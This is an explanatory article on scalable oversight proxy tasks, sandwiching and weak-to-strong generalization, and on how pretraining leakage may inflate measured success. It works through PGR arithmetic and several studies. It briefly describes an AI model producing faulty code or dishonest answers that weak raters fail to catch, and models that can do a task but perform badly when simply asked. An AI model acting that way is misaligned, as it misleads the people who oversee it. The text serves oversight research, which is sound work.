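# Pretraining knowledge leakage in alignment proxy tasks

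## What do sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments test?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers can't yet study this problem in full, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for supervising superhuman AI. In a sandwiching experiment, people who are worse than a model at some task try to get expert-quality work out of it, and experts judge the result. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small AI model acts as the supervisor and supplies the training labels for a larger one. Both kinds of experiment test whether a supervisor can get better work from a system than the supervisor could produce alone. Critics worry that the models had already read much of what the supervisor has to draw out, because they learned from an enormous body of human writing.

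### Work that people cannot judge

Developers steer today's AI assistants mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the assistant's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Their ratings would still shape the model, so a rater who missed a hidden fault would reward the model for faulty code.

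Work on that scale already exists in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of its model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code. No person can digest a proof that long, but it is written in Lean, a programming language with a checker that verifies every chain of logic.

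Most work has no such checker. A machine cannot formally verify whether medical advice is sound, or whether a program does what its user had in mind. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) says that human review has become the slow step even in ordinary software, because AI agents now write code so quickly. Slow review is a less serious problem than impossible review, but both come from relying on human judgement.

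Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this distinction in 2021 using the game of Go. The program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. It is still easy to supervise, because the rules determine who won, and that signal is enough to train on. Cotra wanted researchers to study tasks she called "fuzzy", such as giving health advice, for which nobody can write down an adequate training signal.

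Fuzzy tasks are hard to experiment on. If a system gave better advice than every expert, nobody could grade the advice, so researchers couldn't tell whether their method of supervision had worked. In a proxy task, the supervisor is weaker than the model, but someone else can determine the right answers, so researchers can check whether the method worked.

| Setting | Supervisor | System under supervision | Source of the right answers |
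|---|---|---|---|
| The future problem | People | A superhuman system | None |
| Sandwiching | People without expertise | A present-day model | Experts |
| Weak-to-strong | A small model | A larger model | Labels already known to be correct |

### Sandwiching

Cotra's proposal is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one of her examples, translation between English and French, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from people fluent in both languages to set a standard. They then try to reach the same standard with people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it. The second group cannot judge a translation just by reading it, so they need a procedure. Cotra guessed that a successful one would involve dividing the problem among many people and training models to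 explain themselves in terms the people understand.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a research protocol at Anthropic. The non-experts in this protocol understand the task and make an honest effort at it, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. They may question the model, retrain it or use other tools, but may not take any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they evaluate how far the non-experts succeeded.

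The protocol has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs the task satisfactorily. The experts then compare its performance with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision technique and repeat the process. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt without experts to correct it, because there would be no such experts for a superhuman system. During the experiments, the experts can catch mistakes in the laboratory before they have consequences elsewhere.

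Bowman and colleagues borrow another illustration from Cotra, in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks. The model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The difficulty is getting it to give the good advice it has learned rather than the bad advice.

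A full sandwiching experiment takes a lot of resources, and Bowman and colleagues allowed two relaxations for early work. Researchers may limit participants to chatting with a model they cannot retrain. They may also replace the experts with an existing set of multiple-choice questions and its answer key. The second relaxation makes the experiment much easier to run, but researchers can no longer compare the participants' results with what experts could have got from the same model.

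### How language models acquire and show knowledge

Both designs rely on how developers build language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Knowledge of grammar, facts and familiar patterns of argument improves these predictions, so the model learns much that nobody set out to teach it. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions.

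Researchers have several ways to put a pretrained model to work on a particular task:

- Finetuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.
- Prompting leaves the weights alone. The user describes the task in the input, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model responds.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The probe can only add these numbers up with different weightings, so when it succeeds, the model must already represent the relevant distinction in a fairly simple form.

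Any of these can be used for elicitation, which means getting a model to use or report what it already knows rather than teaching it something new. "Knows" is shorthand for being capable of a task. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable if a small or moderate intervention, such as finetuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform the task well. If a capable model still performs badly when a user just asks, they call it misaligned. Enough finetuning will teach a model new things, however, and no one has fixed the point at which elicitation becomes teaching.

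### The weak-to-strong method

Sandwiching experiments need human participants, and it takes time to recruit them and to pilot a procedure they can follow. Burns and colleagues used a three-step method that needs no participants, and they repeated it for each task and each pair of models.

1. Train a weak supervisor. The researchers finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels for the task. They then have it label a fresh set of examples, and because the model is weak, a fair number of those labels are wrong.
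2. Train a strong student. They finetune a much larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, errors included. The student's finetuning data contain no correct labels except where the supervisor happened to be right.
3. Train a ceiling model. They finetune the same larger model, starting afresh, on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the larger model can do when poor supervision is not holding it back.

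Researchers then test all three models on questions with known answers. If the student scores higher than its supervisor, this is weak-to-strong generalization.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tried the method on 22 language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned each into a choice between two answers. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model must give the best first move, and chatbot conversations, in which it must predict which of two replies a human rater preferred. This last task, called reward modeling, matters for alignment because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

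To compare results across tasks they defined a measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. PGR can also fall outside this range, and is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

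A PGR of 0.5 can reflect a gain of only one percentage point, as when the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling is 62%. A PGR of 1 means that the student matches the ceiling, so with a ceiling of 90% it still gets one question in ten wrong. The ceiling is only the score that one training method achieved, and a better method might raise it. Researchers still use PGR, including in purely mathematical work such as *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which applies it to linear regression.

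Replacing people with a small model makes experiments quick and lets researchers test any pair of models on any task that has correct labels. But the supervision is less realistic, because a small language model may make different errors from a person working beyond their expertise, and the student's success depends partly on what kinds of errors its supervisor makes.

### Why a student might beat its teacher

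On the face of it, the student should not outperform its supervisor, because finetuning trains it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, a third of which may be wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the labels should perfectly copy its supervisor, giving a PGR of zero.

They expect better because the student does not start from nothing. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate that distinction to the student, not teach it.

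A supervisor might, for example, label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable but often mislabel sarcastic ones. The student has pretrained on far more text and can already distinguish sincere praise from mockery. Most of the labels match whether the reviewer liked the film, which the student can easily detect, so the quickest adjustment during finetuning may be to label reviews on that basis. The student would then correctly label sarcastic reviews that the supervisor got wrong. This result depends on the supervisor's errors being harder to learn than the correct labels. If the supervisor marks every review containing the word "brilliant" as favourable, the student can learn that rule too, and it will then repeat the mistake.

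Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a mathematical version of this idea. They represent each input as a list of *d* numbers and assume that the right score for a task depends on a single direction in that *d*-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search to a much smaller subspace of *s* dimensions, but the exact direction is still unknown. A weak model that specialises in the task labels the training examples. Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model then finds the direction after a number of examples that grows roughly as *s* to the power 3/2, however large *d* is. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A model that had to search the full space would need at least on the order of 10,000.

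The theorem makes the idea of elicitation precise, but its conclusion depends heavily on Awano and Suzuki's assumption that pretraining has already located the right subspace. They also guarantee only that the student's error falls to roughly the level of the weak model's. In this account, the student's advantage is that it learns the task efficiently while keeping its other abilities. The proof does not show that it becomes more accurate than its teacher on the task the teacher specialises in.

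Prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model. The student trains on too few of the teacher's labels to copy the teacher exactly.

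## What is pretraining leakage, and how could it mislead?

Pretraining leakage occurs when pretraining data contains human-level knowledge that the experiment treats as beyond the supervisor. In today's experiments, the strong student learned much of what it knows from text written by people who are good at the task. This could make weak supervision look more effective than it would be for a system whose knowledge no person has written down.

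### The rule against expert data

Concern about pretraining leakage predates the term. When Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she wanted tasks for which no existing dataset demonstrates what people want. If such a dataset existed, developers could train on it and would learn little about supervising a model that knows more than they do.

A commenter on the post put the condition more strictly, saying that experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process", along with any data from them. The commenter thought this requirement made the problem interesting but expected many readers to miss it. Ajeya Cotra agreed in her reply and said she should have emphasised it more in the post. The commenter also gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that works across domains without major conceptual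 progress on alignment.

The commenter's reason was that people tend to reward work that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. Suppose a business owner who doesn't know the law draws up a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. The commenter would expect an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better one, and thought that centuries of practice had produced no good solution for owners without that expertise. Researchers could skip this difficulty by training a model on the expert owner's contracts, but then they wouldn't find out whether an ordinary owner could have got the same quality from the model.

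Other commenters made the same point in different ways. In the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's post, one feared that the problem would be "too easy for supervised learning", because anyone who wanted expert medical advice from GPT-3 could finetune it on a corpus of such advice. Another suggested that whether the model is superhuman might not matter much in itself. The important thing might be to get answers out of a model "without putting them in", for example without finetuning it on medical advice filtered for quality.

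Both of these commenters had finetuning in mind, but a model can learn the answers much earlier, during pretraining. Cotra's example of health advice from GPT-3 relies on what the model had read about symptoms and remedies, and doctors and medical researchers wrote much of that material. Read strictly, the rule Cotra endorsed excludes her own example and every language model pretrained on the open web.

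A looser reading covers only the data that researchers add during the experiment. Bowman and colleagues' protocol follows this reading, since it forbids participants to open a medical textbook but allows them to question a model that may have learned from one. Under this reading, experts can still grade the result, and their labels do no harm if researchers use them only to measure success. But the model was already exposed to expert writing during pretraining, and keeping the graders out of the training run does not change that.

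### The statement by Burns and colleagues

Pretraining leakage is Burns and colleagues' name for one of two main ways in which their experiments differ from supervising superhuman models. Their pretraining data implicitly contain supervision from people, so the strong student has already observed human-level performance on many of the tasks, which may make its abilities artificially easy to elicit. The other difference, imitation saliency, is that a superhuman model may represent human judgement so well that it copies human errors.

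Their example is SciQ, a set of simple science questions and one of their 22 language datasets. They consider it highly likely that similar questions appear in some form in the data OpenAI used to pretrain the GPT-4 family. The student's pretraining data could have included them in online forum posts, or as slightly reworded versions of the same task. They report no count of matching questions, so this is a judgement about what the data probably contains.

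A superhuman model may never observe superhuman performance in this way. Burns and colleagues expect that its most important abilities may be latent, for example because it learned them through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating people. Latent knowledge can also come from human text. A commenter on Cotra's post speculated that GPT-3 could read what Reddit users write about the side effects of their medicines and work out a pattern that medical science has not found. Each post would report only one person's experience, so a doctor who asked the model for the pattern would be asking for something it had never seen stated.

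Burns and colleagues say that latent abilities may "intuitively" be harder to elicit than ones a model could have observed, and that their results could therefore be overly optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning. A base model should respond best to prompts that resemble familiar text. If the web is full of science questions followed by their answers, a prompt that ends with a science question strongly cues a correct answer. Finetuning can adapt the model to a format it has rarely seen, so it should depend less on this familiarity.

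Burns and colleagues' conjecture affects how to read one of their own results. On seven of the language tasks, they compared finetuning with prompts that contained five worked examples. Prompting did poorly in most of the smaller models, but in the largest ones it was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. If knowledge is easier to elicit from larger models, this is encouraging for anyone who will have to supervise still larger ones. But the large models may instead have recognised kinds of question from pretraining, in which case the result is weak evidence about latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues left testing the conjecture to future work. If they are right, leakage can distort the ranking of methods as well as their scores, and researchers could choose prompting because it does well on today's tasks, then find that it does worse where the knowledge is latent.

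### Answers, tasks and concepts

A forum post that reprints a test question is a much more direct leak than a forum discussion of the same branch of science. Leakage can usefully be divided into three degrees, according to how close the text comes to the test. The invented test question "Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?", whose answer is carbon dioxide, will serve as an example.

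| Degree | What the pretraining data contain | Example | Can a search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The test item itself, with its answer | A quiz website that reprints the question and gives "carbon dioxide" | Usually, if the wording is nearly the same |
| Leaked tasks | Similar questions with answers | A homework forum where pupils ask what leaves take in and what roots take in, and others reply | In part |
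| Leaked concepts | Only the ideas in which the answer is expressed | An article on the atmosphere that explains what carbon dioxide is | No |

Some cases fall between categories. For example, a textbook sentence saying that plants take in carbon dioxide states the fact without posing the question, so it is somewhere between a leaked answer and a leaked concept.

Researchers can look for leaked answers by searching the pretraining data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This catches copies but misses translations and thorough rewordings. It also requires access to the data, which AI companies often keep private. Leaked tasks are harder to identify. A program can rank passages by how closely they resemble a test question, but a person has to decide how much resemblance is too much. For example, the pupil's forum post asking what roots take in may have taught the model nothing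 about gases, or it may have taught the model the kind of reply that the test calls for.

Searching the pretraining data doesn't help with leaked concepts, because nearly everything people write about plants or air contains some of the ideas in the question, so there is no particular passage to look for. Researchers also couldn't fix the problem by deleting all such text, because a model trained without the idea of a gas could not understand the question.

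For the same reason, keeping a test private does not rule out leakage. The chatbot conversations that Burns and colleagues used for reward modeling came from an unpublished OpenAI dataset, so the student's pretraining data is unlikely to have included the raters' verdicts. But it did include a great deal of writing about which answers are helpful, rude or wrong, and the student could have learned the concepts behind the verdicts from that.

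### The argument in steps

The case against taking weak-to-strong results at face value has five steps:

1. The strong student learned from text in which human experts state or demonstrate the knowledge that the task tests. (Empirical.)
2. Weak labels elicit this kind of knowledge more easily than they elicit latent knowledge. (Empirical.)
3. The student therefore recovers more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling than it would if the same knowledge were latent. (This follows from 1 and 2 if the ceiling stays the same. The size of the difference is an empirical matter.)
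4. Much of what people will need to elicit from a superhuman system will be latent. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
5. Success in today's experiments may therefore not hold for superhuman knowledge. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

Most people would accept the first premise for a language model pretrained on the web, although they might disagree about how much of what leaked was answers and how much was only concepts.

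The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Burns and colleagues support it only with an intuition, but there is a fair argument for it. Whenever an expert's answer occurs in the pretraining data, training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. The model may also use a pattern that nobody has written down to make better predictions, but no comparable step trains it to state that pattern.

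The web also contains a lot of bad answers, and pretraining makes the model better at producing those too. A commenter on Cotra's post described two possibilities for what GPT-3 knows about medicine. It might have a model of the medical truth and a separate model of the mistakes people make about it, so a supervisor only has to get it to leave out the mistakes. Or it might have learned many things that people might say, with nothing to distinguish good advice from nonsense. In that case the supervisor would need an outside source of truth, and the commenter thought Cotra's project would be "basically doomed". The commenter guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere between the two. To the extent that the second possibility is right, training on expert writing does not make expert knowledge easy to elicit, because the model was trained on everyone else's writing as well. A conclusion that the model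 reached by itself might even be easier to elicit, since no popular misconception in the data competes with it.

The fourth premise depends partly on how developers build future systems and partly on what people will want to know from them. If a superhuman model writes a million lines of code, nobody will have written down whether line 600,000 contains a fault, so that answer is latent. But the idea of a fault is common in human writing about software, as is the idea of doing what a user asked. Supervisors may mostly need a model to apply familiar concepts to facts that only the model has worked out. Present experiments would then be closer to the future problem than the fourth premise suggests, at least where concepts have leaked but answers have not. The argument is strongest for knowledge that people have not stated and lack the concepts to state.

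Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that present successes are weak evidence about superhuman systems. They give no reason to predict that weak supervision will fail. They also cast much more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Burns and colleagues found that plain finetuning on weak labels left a large part of the gap unrecovered, and they concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models. If leakage was helping their students, more of the gap would have remained without it, so leakage does not undermine this warning.

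### Why leakage does not always raise PGR

The third step needs care because leakage can affect all three scores used to compute PGR. The ceiling model starts from the same pretrained model as the student, so it was pretrained on the same text. The supervisor may also benefit, because Burns and colleagues used the same pretraining dataset for the whole family of models. Their weak supervisors could have learned from the same forum posts as GPT-4, even if a small model retains less of them.

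Suppose that without any leakage the supervisor would score 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. Leakage might then change the scores in several ways:

| Effect of leakage | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 |
| All three gain 10 points | 70 | 80 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Student and ceiling gain 10 points | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0.67 |
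| Only the ceiling gains 10 points | 60 | 70 | 90 | 0.33 |

In the last row, correct labels bring out the leaked knowledge but weak labels do not, so leakage makes weak supervision look worse than it is.

If the supervisor's score stays fixed, leakage raises PGR when the student's gain, as a fraction of the ceiling's gain, is larger than the original PGR. Let *g* be the student's original lead over the supervisor and *G* the ceiling's, so that PGR is *g*/*G*. If leakage adds *b* points to the student and *c* points to the ceiling, the new PGR is (*g* + *b*)/(*G* + *c*), which is higher than before exactly when *b*/*c* is greater than *g*/*G*. In the third row, the student gains as many points as the ceiling, so *b*/*c* is 1 and PGR rises from its original value of one half.

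In one experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to make the reward modeling task more salient by first finetuning the student on the conversations themselves, without the raters' preferences. This should not have revealed which replies the raters liked. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be a leak similar to pretraining leakage. The extra step also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same step before comparing. PGR still rose by roughly 10–20%. The adjustment removes the part of the gain that student and ceiling share, but it cannot show whether the rest came from greater salience, as they had hoped, or from training on the work of better writers.

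### A mixed test

Averaging causes the more serious problem. Most tests will contain some items that leaked in some form and others that did not, and a single PGR for the whole test hides the difference between them.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model 90% on both leaked and unleaked items. The student scores 90% on the leaked items, where a few weak labels are enough to bring out what it has read, and 72% on the unleaked ones. Its PGR is (90 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 1.0 on the leaked items and (72 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.4 on the unleaked ones. If the test is an even mix, the student scores 81% overall and researchers report a PGR of 0.7. But 0.4 is the better forecast for a superhuman system whose knowledge is latent, because its tasks would resemble only the unleaked items.

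The error grows with the share of leaked items. If that share is *p*, the overall PGR in this example is 0.4 + 0.6*p*. If nine out of ten items had leaked, the overall PGR would be 0.94, which looks like near-perfect elicitation. The PGR on unleaked items, which is the figure that matters for the future, would still be 0.4.

Now suppose instead that the student scores 81% on both kinds of item.

| Items | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student if leakage misleads | PGR | Student if leakage is harmless | PGR |
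|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 60 | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 81 | 0.7 |
| Not leaked | 60 | 90 | 72 | 0.4 | 81 | 0.7 |
| Even mix | 60 | 90 | 81 | 0.7 | 81 | 0.7 |

Here the leak does not mislead. Half of the items still leaked, so the argument's first premise still holds, but the second is false because the student recovers leaked and latent knowledge equally well. This could happen if only the supervisor's mistakes hold the student back, and it copies them at the same rate whether or not it saw the answer in pretraining. A PGR of 0.7 would then be a fair forecast for latent knowledge.

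The bottom row is identical in the two cases, so researchers cannot tell from the overall PGR which one they are in. They have to score leaked and unleaked items separately. Even then, a difference between the scores might not come from leakage. Questions that people often repost online are probably easier or better known than the rest, and a student might recover more of the gap on easy questions without having seen any of them. Researchers would need to compare leaked and unleaked items of similar difficulty.

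The comparison is impossible when concepts have leaked. If pretraining supplied the concepts behind every test question, there are no unleaked questions to score, so nobody can observe the 0.4 in the table. An estimate has to come from a student whose pretraining left out the relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues offer one such experiment as a partial answer, using image models that had seen no labels during pretraining.

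## How much of the measured success comes from pretraining?

Burns and colleagues did not separate leaked test questions from unleaked ones, so their scores give only indirect evidence of what pretraining contributed. But they ran the same method on three kinds of task, and pretraining had prepared the student much better for some than for others.

### Language, chess and reward modeling

With plain finetuning on weak labels, students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) varied a lot. The table gives PGR as a percentage.

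| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | Trend as the student grows | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
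| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low | Extra training on the conversations |

The confidence loss is a change to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. In a simple version from EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with open models, the student trains on an average of the supervisor's label and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For example, if the supervisor gives a statement a 40% chance of being true and the student leans towards true, an equally weighted average makes the training target 70%. The student then learns "true" even though the supervisor's label leaned towards false.

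With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. More than half of what the student recovered in that setting therefore depended on relying on its own predictions over the supervisor's, and pretraining is the most likely source of those predictions.

The order of the three tasks roughly fits the leakage explanation. The language tasks have the highest PGR, and they include science questions and film reviews, which are common on the web. Reward modeling has the lowest, and the raters' verdicts in its data were unpublished. Chess comes in between, and Burns and colleagues describe how it leaked. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves, between players rated at least 1800, about the level of a strong club player. The researchers wrote each puzzle in the same format, listing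 the moves that led to the position. The moves people played in those games are often not the best ones, so in the terms used earlier, this is mostly a leaked task rather than a set of leaked answers.

In chess, PGR falls as the student gets larger, which is harder to explain by leakage. A larger model should retain more of the games it saw, so if leakage makes weak supervision look good, PGR should rise with student size, as it does on the language tasks. Leakage could still contribute to the fall if it raises the ceiling more than the student's score, as in one of the cases worked out earlier. But if leakage can explain both a rising and a falling trend, either trend is little evidence for it.

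The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to pretraining data. The language and reward modeling tasks have two options, while a chess position may allow dozens of moves. Raters' preferences are partly a matter of taste, so even a model with all the relevant facts may not predict which reply a rater chose. Burns and colleagues list the difference between their language and reward modeling results as an open question.

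The training procedure accounts for part of the low PGR on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of about 30–40% on this task, comparable with the other two, by combining the extra training on the conversations, described in the previous section, with stopping when the student scored best on correct labels. They call this stopping rule cheating, since nobody would have correct labels for a superhuman system. The result still shows that a low PGR on reward modeling does not necessarily mean the student lacks the knowledge.

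In an appendix on chess, Burns and colleagues also tested the pretrained models zero-shot, meaning with no finetuning and no worked examples. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model had done zero-shot. PGR doesn't reflect this drop, because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score rather than over the model's own zero-shot score. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the strong model zero-shot 45%, the student 40% and the ceiling model 80%. PGR is (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.33, which counts as a success even though training on the weak labels lowered the model's score by five points. All of the student's lead over its supervisor would have come from pretraining.

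### What prompts and probes bring out

In Burns and colleagues' prompting experiment on seven language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples as with finetuning. Five examples are far too few to teach a model much about science or ethics, so it must have had most of the relevant knowledge already.

One reader commented online that these curves made leakage seem responsible for much of the measured success. The reader argued that if a short prompt recovers most of the gap, the strong model does not need finetuning on the task, and the weak supervisor only brings out knowledge the model already has.

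Burns and colleagues partly answered this objection in the paper by repeating the experiment with prompts whose five labels came from the weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but it recovered as the supervisors got stronger. The strong model was evidently using the labels, including the wrong ones, so eliciting its knowledge was not automatic. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain finetuning on them, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

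The reply shows that bad labels do harm, but not how much the labels helped, which is what the commenter was asking. The commenter's inference also goes too far. If a prompt easily elicits knowledge, that knowledge is salient, and it may be salient because the pretraining data contains human answers. But a concept might also be salient because it helps to predict many kinds of text, even if nobody ever wrote the answers down. Burns and colleagues hoped that models would have superhuman knowledge that could be elicited in the same way, and a prompting experiment on familiar questions cannot test that.

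Linear probes give a finer picture of what the student has before and after it trains on weak labels. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured average accuracy in three conditions, all of which use correct labels at the final step:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fit a linear probe to the pretrained model | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then fit a linear probe | 78% |
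| Finetune on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on flawed labels thus made the right answers easier to read from the model, closing six points of the ten-point gap between the first probe and full finetuning. The model's own output after weak finetuning was noticeably less accurate than the second probe, so some of what the model represented did not show up in its answers. The weak labels seem to have made an existing distinction clearer inside the model while also teaching it some of the supervisor's mistakes. Neither the probe nor prompting shows where the model's representations came from.

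EleutherAI concludes from its replication that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about the tasks tested, at least in smaller models. The group used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on 21 language datasets. It then tried several ways to improve on plain finetuning, including training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels, using alternative objectives, and removing suspect labels with probes. None helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than the standard objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

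EleutherAI also set aside four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. Three concern ethics and one, OpenBookQA, contains elementary science questions. A near-perfect score from such a small supervisor could come from leaked answers, or from some giveaway in how the questions were prepared. Either way, these datasets leave no gap between supervisor and ceiling for the student to recover.

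### Following a student through pretraining

All of these tests use a fully pretrained student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of pretraining instead. Its students are published checkpoints of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Models with about one billion parameters from the same families supervise the students.

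Both tasks involved reward modeling. In HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two replies is more helpful, and in CAI-Harmless, it predicts which is less harmful. The researchers divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples, one with correct labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. Each student trained on the supervisor's weak labels once, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

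Yao and colleagues found that students made from the earliest pretraining checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. For Pythia-6.9B, this held for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Student accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, though it still fluctuated between checkpoints. The pattern was the same in both model families and on both datasets. Because the supervisor stayed the same across checkpoints, the student's pretraining determined whether it beat the supervisor.

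They then asked what had changed inside the models. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe to the model's last layer and compared the probe's accuracy with the student's accuracy after weak supervision. They made the same comparison with evaluation loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table gives R², the share of variation in the students' accuracy that each measure accounts for. The probe figures cover the first 50 checkpoints.

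| Student and dataset | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In three of the four cases, the probe predicts weak-to-strong success better than evaluation loss does. This fits the idea that weak labels work when the student already represents the relevant distinction in a simple form. For OLMo on helpfulness, the two measures predict success about equally well, so the link to success is not specific to the probe in that case.

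None of this separates leaked concepts from better features in general. A later checkpoint has been trained on more discussion of what makes a reply helpful or harmful, but also on more of everything else. It is better at following an argument, recognising a topic and keeping track of a long conversation, and any of these could improve both the probe and the student. The early failures are especially uninformative. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start of pretraining, so the first 15 cover less than 3% of it. A model at that stage barely has a command of English, so its failure to judge replies does not show that it lacked a particular human concept.

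The sweep makes leaked answers unlikely. Pythia's pretraining text dates from 2020 or earlier, and both preference datasets came out in 2022, so Pythia cannot have memorised the raters' verdicts. Weak supervision worked here without leaked answers, but the pretraining text may still have included the tasks and concepts. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare two students given equal amounts of pretraining, with the relevant text included for only one.

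Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that neighbouring checkpoints can generalise very differently even though they have seen almost the same text. In one of their tests, the prompt contains worked sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then a sum whose answer is not 4. OLMo3-32B's accuracy on such questions was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

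Wen and colleagues found similar swings outside weak-to-strong experiments, when they finetuned neighbouring checkpoints and tested how the training generalised. The pretraining data grew by only about 1% between the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, so models with nearly the same pretraining data can generalise differently. Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations in their own curves to errors in the weak labels, but swings in the pretrained models could be part of the cause. Researchers who compare only two or three checkpoints could easily mistake such a swing for an effect of the pretraining data.

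### How pretraining could help without supplying answers

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why weak labels fail early and work later. In their model, the right answer to a task depends on one direction in a *d*-dimensional space. A student starts out pointing in a different direction and turns gradually as it trains.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. When the number of dimensions, *d*, is large, this direction is almost certainly nearly at a right angle to the correct one, with a correlation of around 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. The theory covers tasks in which no linear or quadratic trend reveals the correct direction. For these tasks, Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*. The noise in individual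 examples outweighs the faint signal. A weak supervisor that has partly learned the task does better than this student.

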